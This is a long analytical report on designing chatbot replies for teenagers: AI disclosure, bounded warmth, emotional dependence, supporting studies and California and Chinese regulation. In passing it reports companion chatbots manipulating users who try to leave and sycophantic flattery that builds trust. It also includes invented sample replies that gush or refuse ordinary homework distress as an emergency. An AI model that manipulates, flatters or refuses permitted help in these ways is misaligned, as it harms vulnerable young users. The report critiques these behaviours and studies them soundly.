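The chatbot should say that it is an AI when the boy seems to be treating it as something else, such as when he asks whether it likes him, calls it his only real friend, or wants to know if he has depression. It can do this briefly, as in "I'm an AI, so I can't like people the way a friend does". The same statement does harm at the start of a reply to someone who has just confided something and hasn't asked about it. Product teams told Neugnot-Cerioli that they did not know how often to remind users that an AI is not a person,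 and no experiment described here establishes how often they should.

Telling the boy to "talk to a trusted adult" leaves him with the hard part, deciding who that is and how to begin. The chatbot should instead suggest someone he has mentioned, or ask who would be easiest to tell, and perhaps offer an opening sentence. It shouldn't assume that this person is a parent, since some minors turn to AI after their parents failed to support them. It should also respond to what he said, or the suggestion will feel like being sent away. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* gives some indirect support for involving people. It reports that apps that brought in licensed professionals were safer than the others it assessed, though a professional inside an app is a much stronger safeguard than a suggestion to talk to a brother.

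"I'm always here for you" is false. The service can go down, a parent can set hours when it is unavailable, and a new chat may carry no memory of the last one. The promise also makes people look bad by comparison, because friends are sometimes asleep or annoyed. The chatbot can leave the promise out and end its reply with the suggested next step or a person the child could talk to. It doesn't need to announce that it might disappear, which would sound like a rejection.

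Nobody has tested this whole combination on minors. Support for it comes partly from clinical work and partly from experiments on its individual parts. The most relevant of those experiments compared two ways of sounding kind.

### Relational and transparent style

A chatbot with a relational style speaks as someone who cares. A chatbot with a transparent style also uses kind language but says plainly that it is an AI without feelings. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, compared the two styles in a study of 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents recruited online. The adolescents were 11 to 15 years old, and 13 on average. Of these adolescents, 94% had used an AI chatbot and 58% a companion app.

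Each parent and each adolescent read, in random order, two conversations of 175 and 179 words written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In both, a student complains that a group at school ignored their ideas for a project, and the chatbot encourages the student to raise it with the group. In the relational version, the chatbot says, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the transparent version, it says, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting".

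The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Rating by adolescents | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

They then chose which chatbot they would rather use. Of the 253 adolescents who picked one or said both were equally good, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one, and 19.4% had no preference. Among 264 parents choosing for their child, the shares were 53.4%, 28.8% and 17.8%. If the 27 adolescents who wanted to chat with neither and the four who were unsure are included, about 60% of adolescents preferred the relational chatbot and nearly one in ten rejected both.

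The adolescents rated the relational chatbot 0.41 points more helpful than the other, so designers who drop the claims of caring may make a chatbot less helpful. The abstract describes the two styles as similarly helpful, but this gap is larger than the one for trust, which Kim and colleagues treat as real.

The claim rests on a test with a p-value of 0.082, which narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Missing that threshold doesn't show that two things are equal. The result also looks unreliable. The standard deviations were 1.04 and 1.14, so even if each adolescent's two ratings were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be √((1.04² + 1.14²) / 284), or about 0.09. The gap is more than four times that, and chance would almost never produce one so large.

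The article's supplement also suggests that adolescents found the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful than the transparent one. The difference in helpfulness was clearly significant when the researchers adjusted for companion app use or for diagnoses of depression or anxiety. It disappeared when they adjusted for how often the adolescents used ChatGPT, whether they used AI at all, or whether they had an autism diagnosis. This may be because, in a model of this kind, the test for style estimates the gap for someone who scores zero on every adjusting variable. If the researchers entered age in plain years, for example, the test would estimate the gap for a newborn. A designer who adopts the transparent wording as written should therefore expect adolescents to find the chatbot somewhat less helpful.

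The adolescents who preferred the relational style were worse off in some respects than those who preferred the transparent style. Their parents rated their family relationships lower (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10). They reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). Their friendships were weaker than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Parents' ratings of depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

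Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style appeals especially to vulnerable adolescents. Their findings on family relationships support this, but their anxiety scores fit it less well. The large group who preferred the relational chatbot had ordinary levels of anxiety, while the roughly 35 who preferred the transparent one had unusually low levels. Operators can't assume that a teenager who prefers warm language is in trouble.

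The transcripts also differ in more than style. The student tells the relational chatbot that the day was "awful", but tells the transparent one that it "wasn't good". The relational chatbot praises the student as brave, while the transparent one suggests that the group may have overlooked the ideas by accident. The relational transcript is also an extreme version, because its prompt asked GPT-4.5 for a best friend who feels things with the student. The comparison between generations is flawed too, because the parents' answer options described the chatbots as the friendly "best-friend" and the honest "helper", while the adolescents' options had no such labels. The word "honest" may partly explain why parents liked the transparent chatbot more than adolescents did.

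The study's main limitation is that participants read someone else's conversation. A 13-year-old rating a transcript in a 15-minute survey isn't upset, hasn't confided anything and doesn't have to decide whether to send another message. The study can't show whether she would disclose less to a transparent chatbot, follow its advice more often or stop using it. It also can't show whether the closeness she senses in the relational transcript would grow into dependence or fade after a week of the same phrases.

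The bounded reply falls between the two transcripts. "That must have stung" is as warm as anything in the relational transcript, but it doesn't claim a feeling or a commitment. Much of the transparent transcript's stiffness comes from habits unrelated to these limits, such as calling the student's day "challenging" and citing what many students feel. The experiment can't separate the effects of these features, and Kim and colleagues propose testing them one at a time. Until someone does, it is a reasonable bet that a chatbot can be warm without making promises.

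### What OpenAI, psychologists and child-safety groups advise

OpenAI has written some of these limits into its rules. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. They apply to users aged 13 to 17 and rest on four commitments:

- put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals
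- encourage offline relationships and trusted resources
- treat teenagers as teenagers, without condescending to them or treating them as adults
- be transparent by setting clear expectations

Under OpenAI's principles, its models should take extra care with self-harm, romantic or sexual role-play, explicit content, dangerous activities and substances, body image and disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI presents this as intended behaviour, so the principles are not evidence of how often its models comply.

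The December 2025 announcement says little about how human the chatbot should sound. OpenAI tightened its rules on this in August 2026, when it launched the teenage version of ChatGPT. OpenAI says the revised rules bar the chatbot from using romantic language, fostering emotional dependence, or suggesting that it is conscious or has feelings. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the ban covers terms of endearment, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the model shouldn't call itself a friend. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. These rules would forbid most of the features that define the relational transcript.

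A setting in the same product may undo some of this. Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky of Common Sense Media point out that teenagers can make ChatGPT friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, they argue that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the chatbot says about its own nature. The Kim experiment partly supports this, since small changes in wording moved ratings of closeness by most of a point. A teenager who turns warmth all the way up is also likely to want a companion. An operator could let teenagers adjust humour, length or formality but keep expressions of affection fixed.

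The American Psychological Association (APA), the main US professional body for psychologists, reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles. In a statement OpenAI published with the principles, APA chief executive Arthur Evans agrees that children might benefit from AI tools if they also get enough human contact. But he wants developers to be more protective of younger users, while the principles set one standard for everyone from 13 to 17. A 13-year-old who asks whether the chatbot will miss her may need a blunter answer than a 17-year-old would.

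Evans also says that trusted adults should thoroughly supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them. This advice fits poorly with how minors use chatbots for support, since many tell nobody and some turn to a chatbot because no adult has helped. A carefully worded reply can serve part of the APA's aim without surveillance, by helping a teenager start the discussion herself.

Common Sense Media takes a much stricter view. Its review of ChatGPT and the video app Sora concludes that teenagers should not use AI for companionship or mental health advice at all. In an assessment with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine, Common Sense Media (2025) called chatbots fundamentally unsafe for teenagers' mental health support because ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all regularly failed to recognise common conditions. The experts consulted for Neugnot-Cerioli are closer to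 OpenAI's position, and accept that AI can help a shy teenager rehearse a difficult conversation as long as it doesn't become a companion that is "always there".

These positions disagree mainly about whether the conversation should happen, and less about the reply. Common Sense Media's advice is useful to a parent choosing what to allow. It gives a designer little help once a student has written that she can't face her homework, because the chatbot has to respond, even if only to refuse. The guidelines mostly agree that the reply should be honest about what the chatbot is and steer the teenager towards people. They offer less on how to be useful, so the question and the small step have to come from an understanding of the student's problem.

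### Telling users where the limits are

Being honest about limits can also mean telling users in advance what the chatbot can't do. In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning on 768 college students in China, all aged 18 or older, with an average age of about 21. The researchers excluded nine respondents who were under 18.

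The students read a description of a chatbot that their university had supposedly introduced to help with stress, sleep and study pressure. A quarter read only the description. Another quarter also read a warning that the chatbot couldn't replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis help, and that users should contact professionals if their distress was severe or urgent. The third group read a privacy assurance instead of the warning, and the fourth read both.

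| Average score, 1 to 5 | No message | Warning only | Warning and privacy assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of relying on the chatbot too much | 3.10 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help when needed | 3.34 | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot as a supplement | 3.28 | 3.48 | 4.00 |

On its own, the warning lowered the risk of overreliance and raised the intention to seek help, each by about 0.6 standard deviations. These are sizeable effects for a few lines of text, but the questions closely followed what the warning said. A student who has just read that severe distress calls for a professional will naturally agree, a minute later, that she would contact one. Participants in the study did not talk to a chatbot or have to make an appointment.

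The rise in willingness to use the chatbot is more interesting, because a warning could easily have put students off. The rise suggests that young adults may take a plain statement of limits as a sign of honesty. But the effect was small without the privacy assurance, and the questions were about using the chatbot in appropriate situations, which is easier to agree to. Whether a 14-year-old would react the same way is unknown.

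Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the warning when someone first opens the chatbot and again when a user mentions serious distress. The first warning is easy to justify because it means the chatbot doesn't have to recite its limits to a boy who has just said he feels left out. The privacy message matters too, provided it is true. A minor who believes that deleting a chat removes every copy should learn otherwise before she confides something, and an operator that can't guarantee confidentiality shouldn't promise it to encourage her.

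### Rewriting a bad reply before the user sees it

A model told to be warm and keep its limits will still sometimes gush or refuse. An operator can add software that checks each reply and rewrites the bad ones. *CR4T* (Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers) describes a system of this kind that An, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for teenagers.

A small classifier first sorts the user's message into one of five areas, including self-harm and emotional distress. The chatbot then drafts a reply, and the software checks whether the draft is unsafe or would shut the conversation down. If the draft has neither problem, the user receives it unchanged. Otherwise, a language model revises it using that area's rules on what to remove and what to add. For emotional distress, the model removes any details of self-harm methods, acknowledges the distress, and encourages healthier coping and support from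 others.

An and colleagues ran 513 test messages through four small open models, producing 2,052 replies. They classed 262 of the replies as bad, including 237 refusals. The system turned 177 of the 262 (67.6%) into replies that were both safe and responsive. Its success rate ranged from 34% for replies from a Llama model to 96% for those from a Qwen model. It repaired 21 of the 29 bad replies to messages about self-harm and mental health.

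Rewriting only selected replies cut refusals from about 12% of replies to under 4%, while rewriting every reply cut them only to about 9%. One cautious model refused more often after all its replies were rewritten. A designer who wants to fix a few cold replies would therefore do better to rewrite only those.

Refusal looks like the main failure of chatbots with teenagers in these figures largely because of the test messages chosen. Most came from collections designed to probe risks to children, including requests for help with illegal acts, some of which a chatbot should refuse. An and colleagues counted every refusal as a failure. They also tested single messages with no earlier conversation, used two language models to judge the quality of the rewrites, and involved no teenagers. The results support only the conclusion that software can often turn a dead-end reply into one that offers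 something. They don't show that a teenager would find the new reply helpful.

An operator could also have the software catch the opposite fault, such as promises of constant presence and claims of love or friendship. That would probably be easier than detecting danger, because such phrases are fairly predictable, but An and colleagues did not try it. Their classifier reads only the latest message, so it would miss anything that depends on earlier ones, such as a question a student has already asked four times.

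### Would a limited reply drive teenagers away?

A teenager who gets a stiff reply can leave for a companion app that tells her it loves her. In the Kim experiment, adolescents chose the relational chatbot over the transparent one by nearly five to one, and those who chose it had weaker family relationships on average. Making a chatbot less warm could therefore drive away the users with the least support elsewhere.

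The point is strongest against refusals and scripts. A student who writes that she can't face her homework and receives a helpline number learns that the chatbot treats ordinary misery as an emergency. A fixed paragraph of sympathy may work once, but by the third time she will recognise it. Both faults come from giving the model sentences to repeat. Instructions that describe what a reply has to do leave it free to use the student's own details, as in this invented system prompt:

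> When a student mentions a feeling, respond to it in one sentence that uses something they told you. Ask at most one question, and only if the answer would change your advice. Suggest no more than one thing to do. Don't say that you care, worry, feel proud or will always be there. If the student treats you as a person or a therapist, say briefly that you are an AI, then carry on helping. If a person could help more than you can, suggest someone the student has mentioned, or ask who would be easiest to talk to.

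Models don't always obey such instructions, so an operator has to test them in long conversations as well as on single messages.

The worry is less convincing as an argument against honesty. Adolescents rated the transparent transcript 3.77 out of 5 for likability and 3.88 for helpfulness, even though it was about as impersonal as a kind reply can be. Some wrote that they appreciated its frankness about being an AI. The Chinese students became slightly more willing to use a chatbot after reading what it couldn't do. The young people Hopelab interviewed valued practical detail and the absence of judgement, and a chatbot can offer both without claiming to care.

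None of this measures whether real teenagers leave. An operator could test that by giving different users different styles of reply and recording who stops replying after a disclosure, but a girl who stops because she has gone to talk to her sister would look the same in the logs as one who has moved to a worse app. If the bounded replies do lose some teenagers to companion apps, making the replies more specific and useful is a better remedy than adding affection, which would win those users back by copying the feature that makes companion apps risky.

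### Replies to the chemistry student

The student in the earlier example had a chemistry test in the morning and wrote at 8:25 that she couldn't make herself start the review sheet. An eager chatbot might answer:

> Ugh, I hate that you're stuck! You're so smart, and I know you'll smash it. If you need to take tonight off, that's totally valid. I'm always here, so tell me everything!

The reply claims to hate something and promises to be there always, but its other faults are worse. It praises her for being smart with almost no evidence, which will sound insincere if she thinks she is stupid. It suggests a night off before finding out whether she is tired or afraid, and if she is afraid, the night off rewards her for avoiding the sheet. Inviting her to tell the chatbot everything also gives her a pleasant way to avoid chemistry for the evening.

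An overcautious chatbot might send this instead:

> I'm an AI and can't help with emotional issues. Please speak to a trusted adult or a mental health professional.

Every word may satisfy the company's lawyers, but she had asked for help with a review sheet. The reply treats a common complaint as an illness, and she may conclude that it is safer to mention only chemistry in future. A better one would be:

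> It's hard to start when the test is tomorrow. When you open the sheet, do you not know where to begin, or do you know and still want to close it? If you'd rather just get going, you can paste in one question and ignore the others for now.

The middle of the reply is a single question with two likely answers, which is easier for a tired student than an open one. The next step depends on her answer. If she doesn't know where to begin, the chatbot can help her sort the topics, and she can also move forward without discussing it if she doesn't want to. The chatbot doesn't mention that it is an AI, since she hasn't mistaken it for a person, and it doesn't suggest that she talk to someone, since nothing so far calls for more help than it can give.

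She answers that she has opened the sheet five times and feels sick each time. The chatbot now has a reason to favour a brief attempt over rest:

> That sounds horrible, and closing it probably helps for a minute. You could find the question most like the aluminium one you got right earlier and give it five minutes, even if it goes badly. If someone's home, you could do it at the table with them.

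The reply bases its encouragement on something she did, so she can check it. Five minutes is short enough to attempt while feeling sick, and telling her she can do badly removes one excuse for waiting. The person at the table doesn't need to know any chemistry.

Later that evening she starts asking whether she will be OK if she fails. The first time, the chatbot should simply answer. Suppose it works out from what she has said that a score of 40 would take about four points off her grade. By the fifth time, with no new information, she is looking for certainty, and the obvious kind reply makes matters worse:

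> Yes, I'm sure! You're going to be completely fine, I promise. Ask me as many times as you need to.

The chatbot can't know that she will be fine, and it invites a sixth request. A more careful model might avoid the promise and work out what happens if she scores 30, or 20, or misses the test altogether. That looks more responsible, but it gives her a fresh set of numbers to worry about. Telling her that she has already asked five times and will get no more answers would end the loop by shaming her. The following reply instead tries to turn her request for reassurance into one for support, the approach that interests Halldorsson and Salkovskis:

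> The answer is still that a 40 would take about four points off your grade. I can't promise how tomorrow will go, and hearing the answer again probably won't make you feel sure. You sound really scared. Could you tell someone at home how you're feeling before you try one more question or go to bed?

The reply repeats the fact once, in the same words, so the student doesn't have to wonder whether the answer has changed. It then explains why another answer won't help and turns to her fear, which another person can respond to. She can do a problem or go to sleep while she is still scared. The reply doesn't need to add that the chatbot is an AI, because her chemistry teacher couldn't promise how tomorrow will go either.

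Clinicians developed the method behind this reply for anxiety disorders, and nobody has tested it on healthy teenagers. The student may simply be nervous, but the reply is gentle enough to do little harm in that case. The reply depends on the model seeing her four earlier requests. If she asks a sixth time, the chatbot can reply more briefly, but it should keep the same answer, because new wording would give her something new to doubt.

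## Preventing dependence over weeks of use

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that is hard to cut back or that displaces contact with people. It shows only across weeks of use, so a reviewer reading any one reply would find nothing wrong. Suppose the chemistry student turns to a chatbot before every test and gets good replies all term. By the fourth test, she has stopped texting the friend she used to revise with, and she panics when the app is down.

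Experiments with adults suggest how the habit could form. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reports that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Over a week, each day's use brought relief, but the relief did not build up from one day to the next. Users whose loneliness returns by the next day have a reason to come back daily.

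### Signs of dependence in teenagers' posts

The most detailed account from minors is a Drexel University study, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026). It covers 318 posts by apparent 13- to 17-year-olds on Character.AI's Reddit forum. The researchers searched posts from January 2023 to April 2025 for words such as "addict", "attach", "unhealthy" and "quit", and had 5,535 after removing duplicates and deleted posts. They used an OpenAI model to identify 497 whose writers stated or strongly implied that they were teenagers, then discarded the irrelevant ones by hand. On 100 test posts, the model's classifications agreed with a researcher's well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.74).

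One researcher then looked for six signs from a standard model of behavioural addiction, which psychologists also apply to gaming and social media.

| Sign | Meaning | Most common form in the posts | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Use clashes with the rest of life or with the user's own wishes | Frustration at being unable to stop | 60 (18.9%) |
| Salience | The chatbot dominates thoughts and routines | Attachment to a character | 43 (13.5%) |
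| Withdrawal | Distress when it is gone | Anger or grief when the site changed | 22 (6.9%) |
| Relapse | Quitting and coming back | Deleting the app and reinstalling it | 15 (4.7%) |
| Tolerance | Needing more for the same effect | Casual use that became serious | 13 (4.1%) |
| Mood modification | Using it to change a feeling | Feeling better after a chat | 13 (4.1%) |

Another 40 posts described putting Character.AI ahead of everything else, and 24 described damaged friendships or growing isolation. One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, nearly 13 hours a day. Another had skipped classes to chat.

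Some of these signs are weak evidence of dependence. People complain when any product they like gets worse, and most users hope to feel better after a chat. Failed attempts to stop are stronger evidence, as is giving up friendships, sleep or hobbies.

Namvarpour and colleagues call emotional support the main reason the teenagers started using the app. They counted 39 posts about coping with stress or distress, 24 about loneliness and 13 about mental health support. A post can fall into several groups, so between 12% and 24% of the posts included an emotional reason. No more than 6% mentioned creativity or boredom, and most included no reason. In some of the emotional posts, the writer also seems to describe why they use the app now, which may not be why they started.

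Many of the writers wanted to stop, and 36 posts asked for advice on how. Fewer explained what had reduced their use. In 18 posts, the urge had faded after the teenager made friends, began a relationship or became busy with other things. In 17, the teenager had lost interest because Character.AI had become too censored. The 18 posts about friends, relationships and other activities give some support to chatbot replies that steer teenagers towards people. So does a study that De Freitas describes, in which daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion chatbot, though the human pairs had also met briefly.

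These percentages don't measure how common dependence is. The researchers searched for the vocabulary of addiction, so they were bound to find posts about it and would rarely find teenagers who use the app happily or have never noticed a problem. Nobody verified the writers' ages. The posts also concern a service built around characters, so their writers may have little in common with a student who confides in a homework assistant twice a term.

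The study is most useful to operators as a list of things to look for. Total time is a poor sign of dependence, since Surgo Health found that some of the heaviest users were mainly learning and creating. A combination of signs is a better warning, such as when a user seeks comfort on more and more nights and says that she has tried to stop or that she prefers the chatbot to her friends. The chatbot could then ask what she has stopped doing lately and help her restart one part of it. Calling her an addict would add to the kind of shame found in 18 of the posts.

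### Memory, personas and voices

Designers have little direct evidence to guide their choice of features. De Freitas's review, which draws mostly on adults, describes no experiment that switched any of the features below on or off for minors. California's Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), still sets defaults for several of these features from 1 July 2027.

Memory lets a chatbot use earlier conversations in new ones. Adam's Law requires operators to turn it off for minors unless a parent turns it on. Operators may leave it on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective controls, such as ones that stop the chatbot from reviving risky topics. The argument for turning memory off is that a chatbot that asks about last week's quarrel seems more like a friend. But without memory, a student has to explain her situation every time, and the chatbot can't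 notice that she has asked for the same comfort 12 nights in a row.

Namvarpour and colleagues are more favourable to memory. They cite research in which users felt valued when a chatbot followed up on a health complaint they had mentioned. This shows why people like memory, but it is also a reason to expect attachment. A sensible compromise is for the chatbot to remember schoolwork and signs of risk but forget the details of friendships and feelings. The law seems to allow this, because its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety or for educational settings.

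The evidence on personas comes from comparing adults who use different products. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, according to De Freitas, while ChatGPT users ranked it below all their human relationships. People who want a companion choose Replika, so the persona may explain only part of the gap. Removing human-like language also has a drawback, since the adolescents in the Kim experiment rated the less personal transcript lower for likability and trust. De Freitas would keep a companion's constant availability and validation, arguing that attachment can be good for people. That is harder to justify for a 14-year-old, who is still learning to deal with friends who are sometimes busy or disagree.

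The closest experiment on voice comes from MIT and OpenAI, whose researchers had nearly 1,000 adults use ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. Heavy users were lonelier and more dependent overall. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) quotes a campaign group that cites this link in favour of tighter rules. However, participants chose how much to chat, so the lonelier ones may simply have chatted more. The trial gives no strong reason to deny teenagers a voice mode, which also helps those who struggle to read or type.

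### Romantic role-play

Minors in the keyboard study role-played romance more often than they asked for comfort. Some of the Drexel posts describe a character as a girlfriend or lover. One teenager thought about a character all day for months, and another saw no reason to keep using the chatbot after finding a boyfriend.

The closest anyone came to trying a restriction on minors was when Character.AI tightened its filters while they could still chat. Teenagers complained that the filters blocked even hugs, and some left. Namvarpour and colleagues treat these departures as an unintended harm because the teenagers' needs remained unmet. But a duller app may have helped those who had been trying to quit. The study didn't follow anyone who left, so it can't show whether leaving helped or harmed them.

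Adults felt something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play from their existing relationships with its chatbots. Their Reddit posts expressed more sadness and loss than ChatGPT users' posts did after a major model update. Both Adam's Law and OpenAI's rules for teenagers aim to keep romance out of the chatbot's replies from the start. Teenagers lose some fiction and perhaps some harmless practice at flirting, but this loss is small compared with the benefit of avoiding an attachment that someone may later have to break.

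### Calling users back and discouraging them from leaving

A notification such as "I've been thinking about you" can restart a habit that was fading. Adam's Law turns off push notifications for minors unless a parent allows them. This also blocks reminders a student wants, such as one to revise at six o'clock. If a parent allows notifications, the operator could limit them to reminders the student has set and not let the chatbot add its own reasons to return.

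The evidence is better on what happens at the end of a chat. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms that found all five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One character wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described grabbing the user's wrist. In an experiment with members of the general public, which wasn't designed to test teenagers, such tactics significantly increased engagement.

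De Freitas argues that these messages work by making the user feel responsible for the chatbot. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who seems to need her. De Freitas expects adolescents to be especially vulnerable, because their sensitivity to other people develops faster than their impulse control. No one has tested this, but one teenager in the Drexel study who had deleted the app felt guilty about abandoning the characters.

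Users lose almost nothing if an operator bans these tactics, so the operator needn't wait for a trial in minors. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. When the chemistry student says she is going to bed, the chatbot can reply "Good night, and good luck tomorrow" without adding a question, because even a caring question gives her a reason to stay.

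### Break reminders, time limits and night hours

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours in a continuing conversation with a known minor. The reminder may interrupt a very long session, but dependence can also grow through short visits. A girl who seeks comfort for 40 minutes every night would spend 60 hours with the chatbot in three months and never see a reminder.

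The reminder must also say that the chatbot isn't human, which few of the Drexel teenagers needed to hear. One felt anxious when away from a character, and felt bad while talking to it because it was fake. Another said knowing it was only AI had deepened their isolation. A reminder is more likely to help if it gives the user something to do next. Namvarpour and colleagues cite studies of teenagers on social media in which casual, non-judgmental nudges reduced mindless use, and suggest working such nudges into the conversation. A student halfway through describing a bad day could still find them unwelcome.

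A time limit doesn't depend on the user's willingness to stop. Character.AI limited minors to two hours a day before its ban, but for less than four weeks, which is too short to reveal much about dependence. Adam's Law sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change. It doesn't specify a minimum wait between sessions. These limits would have prevented most of the use by the teenager who chatted for 89 hours in one week, but wouldn't affect the girl who chats for 40 minutes a night.

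The chemistry student's evening shows the drawbacks a limit can have. If the clock ran continuously from 7:10, her first session would end at 8:10, before she mentioned that she couldn't start the review sheet. A second session begun immediately would end at 9:10, five minutes before she asked whether she would be OK if she failed. The limit would have prevented her repeated requests for reassurance and might have led her to go to a parent. But she would have had no help with the chemistry and no reply when she typed "what's the point" at 11:20.

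An operator can reduce this disruption by warning the student ten minutes before the limit, letting them finish the current problem and saving the conversation. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research on video games in which players were less frustrated when they could save their progress before leaving. Crisis help should stay available after the limit. Some users will get round the daily limit with another account or another company's chatbot.

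Adam's Law has no night-time curfew, so a child could use both permitted hours after midnight. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can already block ChatGPT at chosen times. Blocking it at night may protect sleep, which some of the Drexel teenagers said they were losing, but it removes the chatbot when other people are hard to reach. A gentler option is for the chatbot to keep late-night replies short and encourage the teenager to sleep, unless there are signs of danger. This option is a design judgement, and its effect on minors' sleep or dependence is unknown.

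### What the laws require

| | California, SB 243 | California, Adam's Law | New York, as signed in 2025 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties to minors end on 1 January 2027 | Most duties from 1 July 2027 | Since November 2025 | Since 15 July 2026 |
| Reminder that it is AI | At least every three hours for known minors | Periodically in long conversations | At the start and at least every three hours, at all ages | All ages, with extra reminders for minors |
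| Breaks and limits | Break reminder every three hours | One hour a session, two hours a day | None | Break reminder after two hours at all ages, and time limits for minors |
| Romance with minors | No specific rule beyond sexual content | Reasonable measures to prevent it | None | No virtual partners |
| Parents | No role | Only they can loosen the defaults | No role | Consent for under-14s, and alerts |

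For minors, SB 243 requires only disclosure, break reminders and measures against sexual material (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). An earlier draft would also have required operators to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to chat more, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. Legislators dropped both provisions.

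Adam's Law repeals the duties to minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own protections against dependence begin six months later. For those six months, California will not require operators to give minors the three-hour reminder. Operators would be wise to keep it until the new protections begin.

General-purpose chatbots may have to comply too. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, so one that remembers users and can meet their social needs may count as a companion even if it wasn't designed as one. An operator must find out users' ages or give everyone the protections for minors. The law also requires reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from flattering users excessively, claiming to have emotions or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, but it doesn't forbid a kind reply to a sad message.

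Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* notes that New York's law resembles SB 243. As signed, though, the New York law had no separate rules for minors. It requires repeated notices that the user isn't talking to a human, which address deception more than dependence.

China's rules are the broadest. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. An ordinary homework tool probably falls outside them. Just Security reports that providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, which would rule out the father figure that one teenager in the Drexel study had created for comfort. The rules also forbid "excessively catering to users" of any age in ways that induce emotional dependence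 or damage real relationships. Compliance with this ban is harder to check than a two-hour reminder because inspectors have no obvious measure of excessive catering.

We are unlikely to learn soon whether any of this reduces dependence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, industry groups objected in January 2026 to amending SB 243 because nobody had yet been able to observe how it worked. The objection was reasonable, but waiting would not have helped much, because the annual reports that SB 243 requires from July 2027 cover crisis referrals and protocols, not dependence. Adam's Law requires independent audits, but the first are not due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including many that make specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032. China's rules have been in force for less than five months, which is too short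 a time to judge their effect on a habit that builds up slowly.

### When longer chats bring in more money

Companion apps typically earn more when people use them more, which gives companies a reason to keep features that make leaving hard, even if nobody intends harm. Suppose a team tests a clingy goodbye message that persuades one user in ten to stay another ten minutes. The average session grows by a minute, so a team that judges versions by session length will keep the message. It might keep flattery for the same reason. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) cites Stanford research in which people came to trust sycophantic AI more and wanted to use it again.

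Companies' responses have varied by bill. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, welcomed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2025 veto of a stricter California bill, saying the bill threatened students' access to learning tools. Newsom feared the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of Adam's Law as too prescriptive and burdensome, and a startup group said the costs would fall disproportionately on small firms.

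OpenAI, by contrast, supported Adam's Law. It also worked with Common Sense Media on a ballot measure to regulate chatbots, which they later dropped. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, quotes the company as saying that the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools." A company that sells a general-purpose assistant can accept limits on companionship more easily than one that sells little else, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the rules are easy for the industry as a whole to accept.

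Adam's Law changes companies' financial incentives through penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A $10 monthly subscription would take more than 40 years to bring in $5,000. But the law allows advertisements based on the interests a child shows during a session, so longer sessions could still earn more, up to the daily limit.

An operator can reduce the pressure to prolong minors' emotional conversations by leaving them out of its engagement targets and not treating longer conversations as sufficient reason to launch a change. It could instead ask a sample of teenagers, some weeks later, whether they can stop using the chatbot when they want to and whether they have talked to anyone else about the problem. Their answers would take longer to collect and be noisier than a count of minutes, but minutes could rise either because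 the product is helping more or because users find it harder to leave.

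## Recognising danger and bringing in a person

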